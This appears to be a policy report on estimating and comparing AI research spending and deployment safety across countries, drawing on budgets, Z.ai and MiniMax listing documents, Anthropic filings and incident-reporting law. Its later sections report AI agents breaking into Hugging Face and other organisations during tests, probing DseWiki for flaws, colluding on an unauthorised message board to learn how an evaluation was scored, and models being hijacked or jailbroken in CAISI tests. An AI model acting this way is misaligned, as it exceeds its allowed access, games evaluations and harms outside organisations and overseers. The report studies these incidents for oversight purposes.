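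Both groups counted guidance funds separately because a company can spend an investment on marketing instead of research. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds might have put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. Colvin and colleagues set a ceiling of about $6 billion, their estimate of all venture capital for Chinese AI companies that year, including private money. The top of Acharya and Arnold's range is therefore probably too high.

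All these figures are out of date. The NSFC spent 30.7 billion yuan in 2018, and Luong puts its support for basic research in 2023 at 42.8 billion. AI's share has very likely risen too, so the old percentages would underestimate AI spending today. Newer public data are better for companies and investment funds than for ministries. Beraja and colleagues traced government funds' investments up to 2023, and three AI developers have published detailed accounts since January 2026.

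### What does a yuan buy?

An analyst who has found comparable spending still has to convert it to a common currency. The choice of exchange rate makes a fairly small difference. IDA used about 6.6 yuan to the dollar, CSET used 6.9, and a more recent study of AI companies used 7.2. A billion yuan is worth $152 million at the first rate and $139 million at the last.

A purchasing-power rate makes a bigger difference, because it compares what money buys in each country. Suppose, using a round number for illustration, that 4 yuan buys as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States. The developer Z.ai (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) spent 3.18 billion yuan on R&D in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

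| Conversion | Z.ai's R&D in 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate of 7.2 | 442 |
| Purchasing-power rate of 4 | 795 |
| Exchange rate for computing, purchasing-power rate for pay | 548 |

The third row assumes that 70% of spending went to computing and 30% to staff, which is roughly the ratio between those two costs in Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2025. It is the most sensible of the three, because chips trade internationally and a Chinese company doesn't get them at the low prices it pays for local services.

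Even 548 is probably too high. A general purchasing-power rate reflects ordinary prices and wages, and AI researchers don't earn ordinary wages. Z.ai had 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025 and spent 1.36 billion yuan on their pay, including shares. That averages about $173,000 each at the exchange rate, or roughly $102,000 without the shares. With shares included, the average is slightly more than the $169,000 that CAISI proposed for its better-paid specialist posts, so Z.ai's staff weren't cheap.

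Research grants need a different correction. Grants from China's national science foundation, the NSFC, can't pay any of the lead researcher's salary, while grants from America's National Science Foundation can pay up to two months of it. An NSFC grant of the same size therefore leaves more for equipment and experiments, and the salary appears in a university's budget. Colvin and colleagues think this makes a direct comparison of the two foundations impossible.

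Chip prices vary within a country as well as between countries. The study that used 7.2 yuan to the dollar put the cost of renting one of the Nvidia chips common in China at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, $10 million would rent about 380 to 760 chips for a year, so two governments could spend the same amount on computing and one could get twice as much.

Accounting rules can also make identical spending look different. Suppose a ministry and a company each buy a computer for 600 million yuan and expect to use it for four years. The ministry's budget shows 600 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. The company's accounts show 150 million in each of the four years as depreciation, the machine's annual loss in value. A company that rents an equivalent machine reports rent instead of a purchase.

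Capital expenditure can be a misleading measure of a developer's spending. Z.ai's fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, because the company replaced most of its leased equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, with computing bought as a service, which doesn't. Its R&D spending rose by 45% in the same year.

State-owned firms are harder to deal with, because no rule sets how much of their spending counts as public. Colvin and colleagues treat them like American businesses, because otherwise they would have to guess what fraction of each purchase the government had ordered. This choice affects estimates of who supports Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* looks at the models that Z.ai installs on customers' own machines, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025. Telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6%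 of this revenue in the first nine months of the year, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. If those shares held all year, Z.ai received about 157 million yuan from public customers, or 230 million counting the telecoms companies, and none of this money would appear in an R&D budget.

A comparison also has to treat local governments the same way on both sides. IDA's test leaves out Chinese provinces and cities because it compares China with the US federal government alone. But Colvin and colleagues think Chinese local governments may spend more on AI research than the central government, because they carry out much of national policy. The finance ministry figures that Acharya and Arnold used include local budgets, so CSET's estimate would fail IDA's first condition. The estimate would better suit a comparison with all levels of American government.

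### What two Hong Kong listings revealed

Company accounts avoid some of these problems, because auditors check them and investors can sue over false statements. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both disclosed in their listing documents how much they had spent on computing for R&D.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these documents to check how much of developers' R&D compute spending goes to final training runs. Developers also spend compute on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never release. Epoch AI, where Denain and Wu work, had estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and they wanted to know whether the same was true elsewhere.

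The listing documents gave them the total. Z.ai and MiniMax don't publish what each final run cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is measured in operations per second, so the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed that chips reached 15% to 35% of their top speed for most training, and used rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges. Because developers pay for computing months before a model comes out, they matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

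| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute, $ million | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |

The last column is the product of the previous two. In all three companies, at least three-quarters of the money went on something other than final runs, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. A government grant that covers only the final run of a new model may therefore leave the developer to find most of the computing budget elsewhere.

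The individual shares are much less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% range: 6.4% to 23.5%). That is a low estimate, because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how well chips perform during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make final runs more expensive.

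The R&D totals may be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company costs lists $142 million for MiniMax's R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than the total for the twelve months that include those nine, so the two figures must differ in their definitions or dates. For Z.ai, the same breakdown lists $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of the twelve-month total for the previous half-year. If Z.ai spent $300 million over the twelve months, the share for final runs would be about 9% instead of 12.3%. Z.ai's total also leaves out the cost of any equipment it owned.

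These are also shares of spending rather than of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait between jobs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

### How the rest of the money divides

Epoch AI's breakdown compares the two Chinese companies with Anthropic:

| Share of all expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
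|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included above | 27% | 15% |

R&D compute was the largest cost in each case. The share of spending that went to serving users varied much more, partly because the companies sell different things. For example, customers who run Z.ai's model on their own machines pay for the computing themselves.

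The Anthropic column came from press reports, and the company's listing documents later showed higher expenses. Epoch AI used total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which implies expenses of about $12.7 billion. Depreciation probably explains some of the gap, since the loss in the press reports didn't include it. If the press figure of $4.1 billion for R&D compute was right, it made up 32% of expenses, not 42%.

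Anthropic's spending on computing has since grown from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the 2026 figure, up from at least 52% a year earlier. These are the most detailed accounts of any leading developer, but the filing doesn't show how much was spent on final runs, so Anthropic can't be added as a fourth company in Denain and Wu's comparison.

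### Estimating a laboratory that publishes nothing

Most laboratories haven't published accounts, but analysts can sometimes work out what a single training run cost. They can then divide by the share that final runs take elsewhere:

total R&D compute = cost of final runs ÷ share for final runs

The South Korean model A.X K1 is a good test case. The SK Telecom group's 73-day training run took between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it would have cost $2.7 million to $8.1 million, with a middle estimate of about $4.5 million. The group's chips were newer than the ones Denain and Wu priced, so the true cost may be higher. The table assumes this was the group's only final run in the period.

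| Cost of the run | Total R&D compute at MiniMax's share | At Z.ai's share | At OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million | $12 million | $22 million | $28 million |
| $4.5 million | $20 million | $37 million | $47 million |
| $8.1 million | $36 million | $66 million | $84 million |

The largest answer is seven times the smallest, and the real uncertainty is greater because a fourth laboratory might not resemble any of the three. A prediction interval, a range that should contain the next observation, accounts for this. If the three companies were a random sample, and shares varied by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, the 90% interval for another laboratory's share would run from about 3% to 61%. A run that cost $4.5 million could then imply a total between $7 million and $140 million.

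Analysts can narrow this range if they know something about the laboratory. A developer behind the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have saved it some research. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

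The calculation suggests that spending in South Korea was probably in the tens of millions of dollars, but it can't show how much of that the government paid.

### Which conclusions carry across borders?

The safest thing to infer from incomplete accounts is the rough scale of spending. In 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators compared this with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research. Acharya and Arnold point out that Jamieson hadn't said the money was public or for R&D. Their data make even $20 billion of public R&D hard to believe, because it would have been almost a third of the Chinese government's civilian research spending in 2018. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can rule out the $20 billion figure.

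The structure of costs is also fairly similar across countries. In both Chinese companies, R&D compute cost more than twice as much as staff. At Anthropic, according to press figures, it cost about 1.4 times as much as staff and other costs combined, not counting the computing used to serve customers. A government that wants a domestic frontier developer can therefore expect computing to be the largest expense, whichever country it is in. This is less likely to hold for a university or a small startup, whose researchers may cost more than their chips.

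Company accounts are less useful for estimating national totals. Z.ai and MiniMax published theirs because they wanted to sell shares, and both are small beside Alibaba and ByteDance, where AI development is one part of a much larger business. The same problem exists in the United States, where outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 therefore ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Companies may also do their computing abroad. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax owns no training clusters and that some of its cloud suppliers are in Singapore, so part of its spending may pay for machines that a count of Chinese data centres would miss.

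Accounts are also poor evidence of what a government or company intends. In 2017, China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, yet the NSFC gave AI only 1% of its money in 2018. The government's money for AI was going through other channels or hadn't arrived yet.

The accounts give the least information about safety. Z.ai signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but its annual results report R&D as a single sum and attribute the increase to staff and computing costs. It could have spent a tenth of that sum on safety or almost nothing. Anthropic's filing is for selling shares, which gives the company reasons to sound like an ordinary business. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. If that's right, an analyst who relied on the filing would underestimate Anthropic's safety effort, and might then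 wrongly assume that a company with similar accounts in another country was making the same effort.

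## Can deployment data from one country support safety judgments elsewhere?

Deployment data records what happens once a model is in use, so it comes closer than budgets or company accounts to showing how safely people use AI. Some countries publish very little of it, and analysts may want to use figures from a country that publishes more. This can work for facts about a model that both countries use, but it works much less well for rates of accidents and misuse, because those also depend on what people do with the model and how closely anyone supervises it.

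| Kind of data | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People or accounts that use a service | How often they use it, and for what |
| Tokens processed | Text and other data that models read and write | Who used the model, and whether anything went wrong |
| Use by sector | Share of firms in an industry that use AI | Whether AI drafts emails or runs machinery |
| Model registrations | Products that completed a legal procedure | How many people use each one |
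| Audits | Results of an outside check | Anything the auditors couldn't examine |
| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

### What China publishes

China's government publishes national totals for users, tokens and registered products. TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026) reports that the country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, and ITHome's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破 7 亿人，普及率超 50%* (2026) reports more than 700 million by mid-2026. Counts of accounts can be much higher. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports 1.439 billion registered users for the city's leading models, but the whole country had only 1.125 billion internet users, so many people must have several accounts.

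The official survey behind the 700 million figure found that 76% of users ask AI questions, 47.8% use it for images or video, 37.6% for working with text, and 32.5% for summaries and minutes. People use AI for more than one purpose, so these figures don't show how much of all use goes to each. An analyst would need to know that to adjust an accident rate from another country.

The token figures are harder to interpret:

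| Date | Tokens per day in China | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | More than 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | More than 175 trillion | CCID, a state research institute |
| June 2026 | About 500 trillion | CAICT, another state research institute |

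The administration's figures appear in Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). Zhang noted in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (2026) that no independent data were available to check them. The CCID figure comes from ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026), and the CAICT figure from ITHome's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026). Both institutes belong to the industry ministry, but CAICT's figure for June is almost three times CCID's, so they are probably counting different things. If an analyst divided the same number of incidents by each figure, the accident rates would also differ almost threefold.

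Even an accurate token count wouldn't show how much people use AI. Dividing 500 trillion daily tokens among 700 million users gives about 700,000 tokens each, or roughly five novels. Much of that must come from business software and agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) explains that agents repeatedly look things up, reread their instructions and call other programs.

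International token rankings have gaps too. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in the last full week of November. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models, so they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison also covers only nine top-ranked models, which leaves out 72 trillion of the week's 252 trillion tokens. If all of those tokens went to American models, the Chinese lead would shrink to about twofold. OpenRouter's total for the week was only about half of what CAICT counts in China in a day.

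China's most precise figures are for model registrations. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national regulator and registered 955 apps or features with its local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The procedure covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An app that calls a model already on file needs only the local registration, so dozens of the 955 could use the same model.

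These figures still depend on the cut-off date. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports the regulator's count of 988 filings as of 30 June, while Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) cites an official blue book's count of 924 "by June". The regulator added 120 filings in May and June, so the blue book's count probably stops partway through those two months.

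A long register isn't evidence of either danger or safety, because a chatbot with a hundred users counts as much as DeepSeek's, and a state laboratory that uses its model only internally has no public service to register.

### Incident reports in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models to the European Commission "without undue delay". The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

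The public may learn very little from these reports. Between May and July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Some also looked for security flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but a spokesman wouldn't say when it arrived. Four outside researchers supplied the public figures of 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

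OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A count of formal reports can also miss informal ones. Just before enforcement began, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about break-ins during tests before those incidents became public.

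The AI Office can also demand information. In late August it asked some leading developers about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers could be more useful than incident reports because they would describe safeguards whether or not anything had gone wrong, but the Commission hasn't even named the companies it asked.

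Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, have a separate duty to report incidents. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026 the EU gave companies more time to meet some of the Act's requirements, as Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. If European reports rise over the next few years, part of the increase may come from duties taking effect.

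California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

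The same event may therefore count as a reportable incident in one place and not in another. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that EU law required companies to report an OpenAI model's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover similar incidents in future. The break-in injured nobody, so it might not have qualified in California unless it met the test for deception.

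Other American data come from business surveys and from developers. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, as Eurostat does in Europe, but a firm where one employee uses a chatbot can count the same as one that runs its warehouse with agents. Anthropic publishes breakdowns of the tasks people give its Claude models. These help estimate the mix of uses, although Anthropic's customers may differ from those of other developers.

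### Adjusting for a different mix of uses

Transportability refers to the conditions under which a finding from one population or country holds in another. In the simplest case, two countries differ only in what people use AI for.

Suppose country A records 2 incidents per million chat sessions and 20 per million agent sessions. Chats make up 90% of its sessions and agents 10%. Country B publishes no incidents, but a survey shows that its sessions are half chats and half agents. The overall rate is:

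overall rate = chat share × chat rate + agent share × agent rate

| Country | Calculation | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 | 11 |

An analyst who copied A's overall rate would underestimate B's by almost two-thirds. The adjusted figure of 11 is correct only if chat sessions and agent sessions are each as risky in B as in A.

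Small incident counts make the result less certain. If A's figures came from 10 million sessions, they would include only 20 agent incidents. The underlying rate of agent incidents could then easily be anywhere from 12 to 31 per million, which would put B's overall rate between about 7 and 16.

The shares must also use the same unit as the rates. If an agent session uses 100 times as many tokens as a chat, agents would account for 92% of A's tokens but only 10% of its sessions. Using the token shares in the formula would give A 18.5 incidents per million sessions, almost five times the true figure. China's token totals, even split by use, would be the wrong weights for a rate per session.

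### When the rates differ

Each row below changes one thing about country B, using invented figures.

| What changes in B | Calculation | Result per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the mix of uses | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 | 11 |
| Agents act without human approval, which doubles their rate | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40 | 21 |
| Better filters halve both rates | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 | 5.5 |
| The law requires reports of only one incident in four | 11 × 0.25 | 2.75 reported |

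In the last case, B would appear safer than A, even though its true rate is almost three times as high. B's own reports don't show how many incidents are missing, so an analyst would need another source, such as insurance claims or a confidential survey of companies.

Calculating a separate incident rate for each kind of agent can account for some differences between countries. If agents in country A mostly edit documents while those in country B manage computer servers, the same rate shouldn't be used for both. But dividing 20 incidents among five kinds of agent leaves an average of four for each, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

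### Testing identical weights

Tests of open-weight models carry over better than accident rates, because anyone can download the same weights. Even so, they answer only some of the questions a government might have:

| Question | Can a foreign test of the same weights answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the model write a working attack on a software flaw? | Yes, for the same tools and computing budget |
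| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Yes, for the same language and settings |
| How many people will try to misuse it? | No |
| Will anybody notice and stop them? | No |

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

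Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, saying in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that the report doesn't claim that any model is generally superior.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the tests found no malicious behaviour by the models, such as stealing data. He attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, and criticises CAISI for not testing older American models. These objections weaken Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, since older American models might have done just as badly. The results still matter to a company choosing a model, because an agent that strangers can easily hijack is a risk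 whatever the cause.

A test of DeepSeek would have been poor evidence about Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.2, even though both developers are Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as American closed models.

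Results can also change with the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that required it to develop attacks on software and had no stated malicious purpose. A government that relied on the first result alone would think the model much safer than it is.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It cautions that Z.ai's online service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the American models kept their developers' extra filters, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would for anyone who downloaded them. The findings therefore apply well to a foreign hospital that runs GLM-5.2 unchanged on its own machines, less well to one that uses Z.ai's service, and even less well to the many government-backed models that developers made by retraining open weights.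 Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Test results can also depend on the language of the test. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about topics on which the Chinese Communist Party has official positions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI was testing for censorship rather than safety, but a model's refusals might vary between languages in the same way, so an English test is weak evidence about safety for users who write in Hindi or Greek.

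Estimates of capability depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind leading American models, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. CAISI's evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it can't show whether V4 Pro shares the weaknesses of earlier DeepSeek models.

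Even a good evaluation, such as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, is not enough to estimate the harm a model could do in a particular country. Kimi K3's one complete attack on the simulated company network would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way in. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, poorly defended systems if somebody directs it to and provides initial access. An analyst would also need to know how many such systems the country has and how quickly their owners respond to attacks.

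CAISI's published evaluations are a selective sample, because President Trump's AI plan directs it to publish assessments of Chinese models. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July 2026, a month after the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing assessments. Whatever that order covered, foreign governments can learn more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about the weaknesses of American models.

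### American models that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during tests. A configuration error had given internet access to test environments that should have been isolated.

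These events happened during testing rather than ordinary use, so national figures for users and tokens would not reveal them. One cause was the models' tendency to attack outside systems, which might also appear at another laboratory running the same models. The other was faulty isolation in one company's test environment, which doesn't show whether a laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Beijing has made the same mistake.

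Two of the best-resourced developers failed to contain their own agents, so it would be unwise to assume that a publicly funded laboratory that runs similar tests and discloses nothing has never had such a failure. A laboratory with weaker models might have had fewer incidents, since its agents would be worse at breaking in, but it might also have spent less on isolation. An analyst can't estimate a breach rate from the American cases without knowing how many comparable tests the companies ran, since three breaches in 100 tests would be far more alarming than three in 100,000.

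These cases became public through company disclosures and outside investigations. The DseWiki researchers could count the agents' edits because a wiki keeps a history of changes. A public laboratory's agents might leave no such record, or they might enter the systems of an organisation that does not disclose the breach.

Reporting laws also leave out many public laboratories. The AI Act exempts military systems and models made solely for scientific research. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that would take Britain's Isambard-AI about a year and a half to reach. The accounts of listed developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax don't help either, because they cover spending rather than incidents. Europe has an anonymous channel for staff and contractors to report violations, according to Help Net Security, but it covers only developers and systems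 within the AI Office's remit.

### How much does silence tell us?

A lack of incident reports is good evidence of safety only if the laboratory would probably have reported an incident. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory had a serious incident last year, and then finds no report.

| Chance that the laboratory would report an incident | Chance that it had one, given no report |
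|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

In the 10% row, for example, the probability of an unreported incident is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of no incident is 0.5. If the laboratory reports nothing, the chance that an incident occurred is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%. This is barely below the initial 50%, whereas the chance falls to 9% for a laboratory that nearly always reports incidents.

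A country can look less safe because it is more open. The United States has more publicly known testing incidents than China, but that doesn't show that American laboratories are less careful.

### Borrowing foreign evidence

Before applying a foreign finding, an analyst should:

1. Check that both places use the same version of the model, with the same filters and settings.
2. Check that the tests used the local language and the tools that local users give the model.
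3. Find the local mix of uses in the same unit as the foreign rate, such as sessions.
4. Compare the reporting rules, including who must report and how serious an incident must be.
5. Repeat the calculation with the foreign rates halved and doubled, and drop any conclusion that doesn't survive.

The laboratory's own records would be much better than evidence from another country. For each kind of use or test, they should include the number of sessions, the incidents and near misses under a published definition, and how staff discovered each one. A government that funds the laboratory could make these records a condition of its grant, with confidential access for auditors where publication would expose a security flaw.

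Auditors would also need to look for incidents that the laboratory missed. At 20 incidents per million sessions, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would probably contain none, so auditors would have to search the full logs automatically or focus on the riskiest sessions.
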